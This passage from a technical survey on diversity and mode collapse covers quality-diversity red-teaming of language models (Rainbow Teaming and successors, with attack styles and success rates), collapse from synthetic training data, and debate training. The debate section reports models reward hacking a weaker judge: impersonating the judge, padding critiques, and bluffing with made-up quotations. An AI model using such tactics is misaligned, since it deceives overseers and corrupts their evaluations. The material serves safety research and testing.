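A red-teaming grid might have three topics and three styles, with a judge that estimates how harmful the target's answer to each prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three starting prompts fill the cells for fraud with role play (0.6), hacking with slang (0.3) and weapons with misspellings (0.2).

- **Round 1.** The search picks the fraud prompt. The mutated copy is about hacking, still with role play, and scores 0.4. Its cell is empty, so it goes in.
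- **Round 2.** The search picks this new hacking prompt. The copy uses slang and scores 0.5, so it replaces the holder with 0.3.
- **Round 3.** The search picks the fraud prompt again. The copy lands in the same cell and scores 0.55. The holder has 0.6, so the search discards the copy, even though it beats every prompt in the other cells.

| | Role play | Slang | Misspellings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
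| Fraud | 0.6 | – | – |
| Hacking | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Weapons | – | – | 0.2 |

Four of the nine cells are now full, so coverage is 44%. The sum of their scores, called the QD-score, is 1.7. A search that kept the four best prompts regardless of kind would have kept two role-play prompts about fraud and lost the only prompt about weapons.

Step 3 avoids the feedback loop of policy-gradient training because every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, whatever its score. A parent from one cell can also produce a better solution for another, as in round 2, where the better slang prompt came from a role-play prompt. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

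A cell can stay empty because no solution fits it or because the search missed one. An empty cell in a red-teaming grid is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe there.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for attacks on language models. Its grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, with ten attack styles, such as role play and emotional manipulation.

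The search picks a stored prompt to rewrite and a cell for the rewrite, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell's risk category and then its style. A filter rejects rewrites whose wording is too close to the original prompt's. The target model answers each remaining prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell then stores whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

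After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the 100 stored prompts as successful against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna models. Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cells, so the exchange between cells seems to matter.

The attacks were also useful for training. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 model to refuse prompts from 12 grids, the success rate of prompts from three other grids dropped from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the new attacks still reached a 39% success rate. The 39% figure is the better measure of robustness because the held-out prompts came from searches against the original model.

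Later work has changed what the grid stores and how the search uses it. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains several specialised attackers, rewards them for producing a requested risk category and style, and uses the grid to store training examples. The paper reports a QD-score 26% higher and coverage 28% higher than earlier methods, including GFlowNets. Since the QD-score is a sum over filled cells, these figures suggest the method filled more cells without making the attack in each much stronger. *T-MAP* (2026) extends the grid to AI agents that use tools, and its judge checks whether the agent's actions achieved the harmful goal.

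Grid-based search does not always fill more cells than other methods. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares MAP-Elites with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines an attack. MAP-Elites filled 63.0% of the cells against Llama-3-8B, and PAIR filled 61.4%. Against GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites filled fewer cells than PAIR (227 versus 395) but found vulnerabilities in twice as many (146 versus 73). Neither method found a vulnerability in GPT-5-Mini.

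### Islands and leagues

Island models separate solutions by ancestry rather than by kind. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a system in which language models write and improve programs, runs several populations independently and periodically copies the best programs from one to another. The delay gives a weaker line of programs time to improve before a stronger one arrives.

Populations and island counts are typically small. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands and moves the best ones to neighbouring islands every 25 steps. If the islands form a ring, a new best program needs at least two exchanges to reach all of them. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a language model agent runs each island and decides whether to use programs that arrive from other islands.

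Two islands in this design can still find the same solution, which is a real risk when the same language model writes the programs on both. *RankEvolve* (2026) therefore gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid, with code length and edit distance from other programs as descriptors. These descriptors are easy to compute, but a program can reach a new cell just by getting longer, even if its algorithm stays the same.

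Leagues address a related problem in self-play, where a policy trains against copies of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always learns the best reply to its latest version cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, and never becomes harder to beat. A league keeps past versions as opponents. If each new version is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones, the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each, a mix that no opponent can exploit.

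DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of past and present policies. Some league members trained specifically to exploit weaknesses in the main policies. A red-teaming league would keep using old attackers, so the target could not do well by resisting only the newest one. The league as a whole is varied, but each member can still rely on a single strategy.

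### Several behaviours in one network

Storing many separate models is expensive. Mode conditioning can put several behaviours into one network and select among them with a label in the prompt. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, explain why this can help when a user draws k samples. If two modes solve a problem with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and each gets half of the samples, the chance of at least one success is

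1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

Suppose one mode never solves the problem and the other solves it 30% of the time. With 16 samples split evenly between the modes, the success rate is 94%. A policy that chooses the useful mode in only 3% of samples succeeds 13% of the time, while one that chooses each mode with equal probability succeeds 93% of the time. Most of the improvement from 13% to 94% therefore comes from undoing collapse, not from forcing an exactly even split. A policy that always chose the useful mode would succeed 99.7% of the time, and forcing an even split would lower that to 94%.

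Wu and colleagues tested this on arithmetic puzzles that a model can solve by depth-first or breadth-first search. Even when trained on an equal number of examples of each, the model still committed to one algorithm on many individual puzzles. Training a separate model on each algorithm raised pass@1024 by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one of the algorithms could easily solve. A single model with a label for each algorithm also beat standard training at most sizes, but by less. Dividing the training data at random sometimes helped too, but less than dividing it by algorithm.

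*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) brings the idea to reinforcement learning with a method called MoDA. The policy answers each request six times, under instructions that run from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The reward for each answer is

quality + λ × gate × d − penalties

The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on the scores of five answers from the starting model to the same request. The distance d is half the embedding distance to the most similar of the other five answers, so one outlier cannot produce a diversity reward for the whole group. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. Without the role instruction, the model goes back to giving ordinary single answers.

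The table compares MoDA with two methods that train a policy without roles, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning turned off. DivPO applies DPO to pairs in which a rare, good answer is preferred to a common, poor one. The first three columns show embedding distance, and the last shows average accuracy on seven standard tests.

| Model | Open-ended requests | Hypotheses | Research ideas | Accuracy (%) |
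| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.132 | 0.144 | 0.155 | 62.9 |
| DARLING, its own data | 0.185 | 0.205 | 0.192 | 62.7 |
| DARLING, MoDA's data | 0.203 | 0.222 | 0.541 | 57.9 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.198 | 0.233 | 66.2 |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.547 | 0.176 | 73.2 |

MoDA produces much more variety than the other methods on open-ended requests and hypotheses, but adds little to research ideas. DARLING scored high on variety in research ideas, but quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. Most of MoDA's gain in accuracy comes from HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, on which the starting model did poorly without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, average accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%.

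The roles may contribute little. In a shorter training run, six roles gave an embedding distance of 0.257 on open-ended requests, and one role gave 0.239. Assigning roles without training gave 0.145. The diversity reward probably explains most of the added variety, while the roles give users a convenient way to turn it on and off.

Very high diversity scores also need checking. With reasoning on, MoDA's embedding distance on open-ended requests reached 0.909. Schaeffer and colleagues, using a different set-up, found a distance of about 0.89 between answers to entirely different prompts. On NoveltyBench, MoDA's quality with reasoning on fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so some of the distance may come from worse answers.

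In a published example without reasoning, the starting model outputs *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times when a user asks for a well-received book. MoDA outputs six different books, but four of them have "Night" or "Midnight" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model seems to have generated several of these titles in the same way.

### Choosing the dimensions in advance

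A grid preserves variety only along the dimensions its designers chose. An attack that fits none of Rainbow Teaming's ten styles has no cell of its own and must compete for one with attacks of a familiar kind. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation.

Different cells can also hold nearly the same prompt, since one prompt may combine role play with slang and so fit the cell for either style. Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused effective prompts across many cells. The filter reduces this copying, but it compares only the wording of a prompt with that of its parent, so it can miss a paraphrase.

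One response is to find the descriptors automatically. *AutoQD* (2025) derives them from how often a policy visits different states in simulated control tasks. Text has no equally obvious measure, and *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) combines embeddings with explicit features such as a program's length and complexity. A language model can also suggest descriptors, as in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), but that paper warns that descriptors that look relevant are much easier to obtain than useful ones.

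Another approach is to replace the grid with groups of similar prompts. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) use these groups, or "species", to choose parents. They tested two similarity measures with two grouping rules, running each combination ten times for 2,000 evaluations per run. The variety of the 50 best prompts fell under every combination.

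One rule puts two prompts in the same species if a chain of similar prompts connects them, even if the two are not similar to each other. When an entailment classifier measured similarity, this rule typically put over 99% of the grouped prompts into one species. With embeddings, it typically produced 55 species. Despite this difference, both versions reached a median score of 0.80 for their best prompts, against 0.60 for a search without species.

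With embeddings, 21 species in the top score range covered 20 topics, whereas with the classifier, the top range included 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics. Of those 70 prompts, 34 traced back to a single starting prompt about SQL injection, a way of attacking databases. Designers who give up the grid still have to choose a measure of similarity, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of grid.

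### False successes

MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell, so it also collects the judge's mistakes. Rainbow Teaming tries about 240 prompts per cell after filtering. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of mistaking each harmless answer for a successful attack, and the search kept whatever the judge accepted, 91% of cells would end up with a false success even if the target had no weaknesses.

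Samvelyan and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they replaced the comparisons with scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Success was then higher than with the comparison judge when measured by Llama Guard, but lower when measured by GPT-4. The search also nearly stopped updating the grid once the scores reached their maximum. Comparing pairs of answers avoids that ceiling, and a separate evaluator, such as GPT-4 here, can catch errors that the search has exploited.

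Evaluators still disagree widely about which attacks succeed. On a set of 100 specific harmful behaviours, Llama Guard classified 66 Rainbow Teaming prompts as successful, while the benchmark's own classifier accepted eight. In a cybersecurity test, an automatic evaluation rated every stored prompt as successful against four models, while human experts put the figures between 80% and 94%. A full grid therefore overstates the number of real weaknesses.

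### Narrow mutators and thin budgets

The grid determines which candidates are kept, but a language model writes them. If post-training has narrowed that model's outputs, it may propose the same few ideas for every cell. Rainbow Teaming partly counters this by choosing the cell first and giving the mutator hand-written examples of each style. This forces the mutator to use every category, but it doesn't guarantee variety within a category. CodeEvolve uses several language models to write programs, which helps only to the extent that their outputs differ. *Artificial Hivemind* found that different models often give similar answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that MoDA's variety is also limited by what the starting model can already produce.

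Compute is the other constraint. One Rainbow Teaming run makes 14,000 batched model calls to fill a grid of 100 prompts. Batches usually hold 16 prompts, so this is about 224,000 individual calls. A third descriptor with ten categories would raise the number of cells to 1,000 and cut the attempts per cell from about 240 to 24. In evolutionary program search, *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that redundant starting programs also waste compute on generation and evaluation.

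The cells do not divide the budget as strictly as this arithmetic implies, because a discovery in one cell can improve the solutions in others. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) proposes exploiting what the best solutions in different cells have in common to reduce the number of evaluations. The drawback in red-teaming is that an ingredient that works in every cell also makes the prompts in a full grid resemble one another.

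## Synthetic data generation

Developers use language models to write training examples when human examples are scarce, private or expensive. They prompt a post-trained model for examples, use a scorer to discard the poor ones and train the next model on the rest. Some then have the new model write the next batch. Each step can lose variety. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety in a single round of SFT on text from two teacher models. When the process is repeated, each model also inherits the losses of the one before.

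### Prompting

A pipeline that sends the same prompt to a model 1,000 times relies on the model to vary its answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could vary its answers according to explicit probabilities. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, the model answered A in all 200 calls. For each of seven such targets, including one that required a fixed answer, the model gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

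Raising the temperature does not solve this. On some targets, the top option's logit exceeded the runner-up's by more than 14. Even a gap of 14 would require a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, to produce a 70/30 split, but the developer interface allows at most 2.

The same model could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. Jang and colleagues measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). Averaged over five target distributions, the error was 0.52 when the model made each draw in a separate call and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities or a list of draws in one call, much as in verbalized sampling. The prompts stated the target distributions, though, so describing them was easy.

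GPT-4o answered 100 questions from US opinion surveys as 100 personas, each defined by six attributes such as age, income and party. In a smaller test with repeated calls, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the persona–question pairs. Each persona stands for many people who disagree with one another, so its answers should vary even if one real person's might not. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the human results, compared with 0.22 for a single call asking for the population's distribution. Varying the question's wording and the order of the options between persona calls reduced their error to 0.36.

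Post-training makes the problem worse. In the Olmo 2 family, average error on stated targets rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. The severity also varies a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time it was asked for a random number, while GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer, 73, in only 11% of calls.

Developers can have a program make the random choices instead of the model. To generate customer complaints, for example, the model could list the kinds of complaint and how common each one is. The program would pick a kind at random according to those frequencies, and the model would write one complaint of that kind. Requesting 20 examples at a time is less reliable. GPT-4o's lists of 20 draws came out in nearly the same order in every call, so a second list would mostly repeat the first.

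### Filtering and training once

A scorer that favours typical examples can remove much of the variety in one pass. Suppose the examples are normally distributed along one dimension and the scorer keeps those closest to the mean. Keeping the central 90% leaves 62% of the variance, while keeping only the central 25% leaves 3%.

Whether one round of training on synthetic text does harm depends heavily on how the text was made. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Web pages rephrased by another model were about as useful as the originals. A mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets.

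Training only on textbook chapters that a model wrote from short prompts gave notably worse results. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% did not. A likely reason is that rephrasing takes its content from many human documents, whereas a model writing a textbook has to supply most of the content itself. Kang and colleagues measured loss on held-out human text, which shows how well the trained models covered that text but not how varied the models' outputs were.

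### Mixing source models

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested whether drawing training examples from several models preserves more variety. They fine-tuned 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models on answers to the same set of questions. The answers came from a Llama model alone, from four models of similar size, or from people.

The main measure of variety was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text and equals 1 for perfect prediction. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average perplexity of 1.30 on its own answers. Its perplexity was 1.26 on answers from a version fine-tuned on Llama data, 1.38 on answers from a version fine-tuned on data from four sources, and 2.68 on answers from a version fine-tuned on human data. By this measure, training on four sources increased variety, but only about 6% as much as training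 on human data did. Even that may overstate the gain, because Llama predicts text in the style of Qwen or Gemma less well whether or not the text is more varied. Better evidence is that both sizes of model predicted held-out human answers better after multi-source training than after training on Llama data alone.

Training on synthetic data had mixed effects on refusals. Schaffelder and Gatt combined harmful requests with jailbreaks and counted answers that a judge model rated as both harmful and well written. Among the four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, including the original, the one trained on Llama data produced 36% of these answers, compared with 25% under an even split. In the 70-billion-parameter model, such answers became more common as the multi-source data came from larger models, but less common when data from Llama alone came from a medium model rather than a small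 one.

The researchers suggest that large models have more developed refusal policies, and that these policies conflict when the models' answers are mixed. They did not test this explanation, and no human checked the ratings. The sources differed in style as well as number, so the results cannot be attributed to variety alone.

### Repeating: the Gaussian case

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes how models degrade when each learns from the output of its predecessor. In early model collapse, rare cases disappear. In late model collapse, the outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less. Limited or imperfect learning contributes to collapse, but finite sampling alone is enough to cause it.

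The simplest example is a bell curve, or Gaussian. Draw n samples from it, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n samples from that, and so on. The standard maximum-likelihood fit takes the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because the sample mean sits slightly closer to the samples than the true mean does, each round multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/n

With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, but a typical run retains only about 13%.

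Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance no longer falls. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero in almost every run. A typical run retains about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, because the random changes multiply, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value.

Distinct categories disappear in a similar way. An answer with probability q is missing from n samples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and once it is missing, no later model can learn it. If no new data arrive, only one category eventually remains. Each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, regardless of quality.

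To test this on text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a series of 125-million-parameter models, each on the previous model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more strange text that the first model would almost never have produced. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round, the models degraded only slightly. The researchers generated the continuations by beam search over token probabilities, which favours likely text, so this search method probably caused some of the degradation that they attribute to repeated training on model output.

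### Replacing or accumulating data

All of this assumes that each batch replaces the last. If new batches instead join the earlier ones, including the original data, the pool dilutes each batch's sampling error. In round t the new batch is only about 1/t of the pool, so it lowers the expected variance by a fraction of roughly 1/(nt²). These losses have a finite total. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, cite the resulting limit:

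share of variance left = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100 this is 98.4%, however many rounds follow.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for linear regression. When each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times the first model's. When the data accumulates instead, error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's. The larger dataset explains only part of the difference. If each round uses an entirely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically. *Context Collapse* strengthens the result for replacement by proving that error diverges with probability one and not just on average.

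Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small language models on children's stories. With replacement, loss rose over the rounds, faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, but with accumulation it stayed level or fell. Accumulation helped less for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

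Accumulation is the more realistic assumption for pretraining, because developers rarely throw away human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Replacement is closer to what happens when a team regenerates a whole instruction or preference dataset with its newest model. Neither assumption accounts for the filtering in most pipelines.

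Even a bounded error can be harmful. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a linear model, that if a fixed share p of the training data is low-quality synthetic data, error cannot fall below a floor proportional to p², however much data developers add. Halving p cuts that floor to a quarter, but the floor disappears only if p shrinks towards zero.

### Filtering against an incomplete reference

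Accumulation works because sampling errors are random and shrink relative to the pool. A biased filter pushes the data in the same direction every round. Suppose that a filter leaves a fraction c of each new batch's variance and does not shift its average. With large batches, round t multiplies the pool's variance by

1 − (1 − c)/(t + 1)

so the variance falls roughly as t^−(1−c). For the filter that keeps the central quarter, c is 0.03. The pool retains about 10% of its variance after ten rounds and 1% after 100, although the original data never leave it.

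Qiao and colleagues prove more generally that the variance goes to zero when the data are Gaussian and a filter keeps the examples closest to a fixed target. They have in mind a hospital or bank that checks synthetic data against its own records, which cover only some of the cases that matter. They also simulate other distributions, with 500 examples per round. The table shows how much of the original spread remained after 200 rounds.

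| Original data | Replace | Accumulate | Accumulate and filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stretched bell curve | 67% | 97% | 7% |
| Equal clusters | 56% | 100% | 5% |
| Unequal clusters | 56% | 100% | 7% |
| Heavy tails | 105% | 100% | 1% |

Replacement and filtering together left no measurable spread in any of the four. Larger batches slowed the loss of spread caused by replacement but had little effect on the loss caused by filtering.

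In the data with unequal clusters, the smallest cluster held 24% of the weight with accumulation alone and 16% with both accumulation and filtering. The total spread fell much further than this cluster's weight, so the clusters probably also moved closer together, and the smallest one may no longer have represented the original minority.

Qiao and colleagues then trained image generators using ten reference sets, each with a skewed mix of classes. On a standard set of small photographs, two filters that matched images to the references did worse than random selection in both quality and variety. Filtering helped when the references were representative, and it helped with faces even with skewed references, perhaps because faces share so much structure. The accumulated pool did not include the original training images, so these runs do not test the safer form of accumulation.

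A small language experiment showed the same pattern. A Llama 2 model trained on summaries filtered by comparison with technology news alone did worse on other topics than one trained on randomly chosen summaries. Combining information from several institutions' references improved the image results, and Qiao and colleagues give a way to do this without sharing the underlying records.

### Weak skills get weaker

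Average accuracy can hide this kind of loss in instruction tuning. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write new problems over several rounds, used GPT-5-mini to verify the answers and kept all earlier data, including the human examples. They then used the pattern of questions each model got right to estimate which skills it had mastered.

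On grade-school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved at data handling and at money and finance, where it was already strong, but got worse at algebra and at time and scheduling, where it was weak. Luo and colleagues attribute this to models writing mostly the kinds of problems they already solve well. Verifying the answers does not correct this, because the gap is in the kinds of questions the model writes.

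Luo and colleagues trained five models with Self-Instruct, a common method in which a model writes new tasks from a few examples, and all five scored 0.5 to 0.9 points below versions trained on the human data alone. Their own method, KITE, generates problems for the weak skills and keeps those on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately. Models trained with KITE scored 0.7 to 1.0 points above the human-only versions. The Llama model averaged 45.2% with KITE but 43.2% when the weak skills were not targeted, slightly below its starting score. The skill estimates are rough because a language model labelled the skills. Luo and colleagues did not measure the skills again after KITE, so it is unclear whether the weak ones recovered.

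Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own outputs does not always make it steadily worse. Luo and colleagues cite work by Roe and colleagues (2026) in which models trained this way mostly settled into stable behaviour.

### Synthetic preference and safety data

Preference data are especially vulnerable to the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers, with the difference in reward set to the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. If people split 60 to 40, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, but if simulated raters nearly all give the majority answer and split 98 to 2, it is 3.9. A policy that starts with equal probabilities and is trained with a KL penalty of β = 1 would then give the preferred answer 49 times as often as the other, instead of 1.5 times.

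Jang and colleagues warn that repeated ratings from a model may not be independent draws, though they did not test models as raters of answers. Asking the model what share of people would prefer each answer, and training on that share, may preserve more of the disagreement. Because the survey error was 0.22, developers should probably still check such estimates against human ratings.

Model raters can also favour familiar text. Schaffelder and Gatt had the 8-billion-parameter Llama model choose between news summaries, and its average preference for its own summaries over others' was 0.26, where 0 means no bias. This fell to 0.19 after fine-tuning on Llama answers, 0.16 after fine-tuning on four models' answers, and about zero after fine-tuning on human answers. However, the model fine-tuned on human answers chose each source's summaries about half the time, as a judge choosing at random would.

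For safety data, an incomplete reference is the more serious risk. A filter built from known jailbreaks may discard an unfamiliar attack as a badly written example, so the target never trains on it. Keeping the best examples of each kind, as quality-diversity search does, would protect the kinds that developers already know. People could look for other kinds in a random sample of the rejected examples. If the refusals come from several models, checking them all against one written policy before mixing them might prevent the conflicts that Schaffelder and Gatt suspect.

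## Debate

"Debate" refers to two practices. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the first in 2018 as a way to train models, using reinforcement learning to reward whichever debater persuades a weaker judge. They hoped that honest answers would be easier to defend than false ones. The second practice aims only to produce a better answer. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually without any training.

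Reinforcement learning can make a debater less varied by training it to rely on whatever tactic persuades the judge. Copies of a model that discuss a question lose variety by reading one another's responses. This doesn't change their weights, so the loss doesn't carry over to the next question.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters.) The same policy acts as the generator, which writes a solution, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour,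 and the critic's is 1 − r. The judge stays frozen and can solve only about two thirds of the problems itself.

Without the critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking), and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. One way it did this was by inserting commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

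Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with RLVR on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the last two. This figure is rough because the gap is small and there was only one RLVR run. If RLVR's true peak were at the bottom of its uncertainty interval, the share would be 66%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, which is the more useful result because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't rely on stopping training in time.

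All of this depended on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all prompts, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A critic that almost always wins also leaves the generator little to learn from, because right and wrong solutions earn nearly the same reward.

### One tactic for every question

A critique that persuades a judge because it is long can work on any problem, but a real objection has to fit the particular solution. Kenton and colleagues similarly suggest that hacking spreads so easily to new problems because a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

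The reward also favours bluffing. Suppose that 75% of solutions are right and the judge accepts every real objection. A critic that reports only real errors earns at most 0.25 on average. If a bluff succeeds 40% of the time, whether or not the solution is right, a critic that always bluffs earns 0.40, and one that bluffs only when it finds no error could earn 0.55. As the generator improves, real errors become rarer and the honest critic's maximum falls.

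The critic's behaviour changed as this predicts. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late training it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Conceding is the right response to a correct solution, so an acceptable mode had nearly disappeared. The late critic mostly either pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, or quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution.

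Mode collapse and reward hacking can occur separately. A critic hacks the reward when it wins reward it doesn't deserve, and it has collapsed when it uses few kinds of argument. A critic that fools the judge with ten different tricks is reward hacking but hasn't collapsed, while one that only looks for skipped steps, and is always right about them, has collapsed but isn't reward hacking. The critic that won by length did both. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. Removing the judge's length bias would stop that trick, but the critic might settle on another. Rewarding varied arguments could preserve some honest ones, but it could also preserve several tricks.

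In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), as Kenton and colleagues describe them, the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques, but the generator's accuracy still rose. This can happen as long as the judge accepts correct solutions slightly more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the critic wins nearly every debate, but the generator's expected reward is still twice as high for a correct solution. Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens and used an easier set of problems, most of which the model could solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this explains some of the difference between the studies. The two groups largely agree about the critic, since Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to hacking of the judge unless something restricts the players.

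Kenton and colleagues do not directly measure whether the critic's arguments became less varied overall. They describe its strategies from a partly automated reading of transcripts but do not report how often it used each one. The closest measure is the impersonation rate, but it covers the generator in the run without debate, and solutions that share a trick may still differ in their mathematics. A direct test would sort critiques by type at several points in training and compute the effective number of types. It should treat right and wrong solutions separately, because a critic that raises the same objections to both does not help the judge tell them apart.

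A critic that can identify wrong solutions does not necessarily write useful critiques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate between untrained models helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on true labels, and it learned to classify solutions reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. If so, informative arguments are harder to learn than persuasive ones and will tend to disappear first during training.

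An older design guarantees some variety by assigning sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debaters therefore argue both stances, but they can still defend every stance in the same way.

### When a collapsed policy looks like an equilibrium

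A narrow range of arguments is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use debate as evidence that a system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case makes four claims:

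1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

An equilibrium matters because a debate examines only one line of argument out of a huge tree of possible ones. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though nearly all the other moves go unplayed. This works only if each debater picks the line that most damages the other side's case. If a critic always attacks the wording of the question, the debate will never reach a false claim in the third step of the argument.

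Rewards that have stopped improving and outputs that look reasonable are evidence only that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. The policy gradient multiplies an argument's advantage by its probability, so the gradient is close to zero both when no better argument exists and when a much better one exists but the model is extremely unlikely to produce it.

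Suppose that a critic's usual objection wins 10% of the time, and that another objection would win 90% of the time but the critic samples it with a probability of only one in 100,000. The push towards the better objection is then only 0.00001 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.000008, and the objection has a 45% chance of never appearing in 80,000 sampled critiques. The reward curve would be flat, and the generator could keep winning with a bad argument that the critic was capable of refuting.

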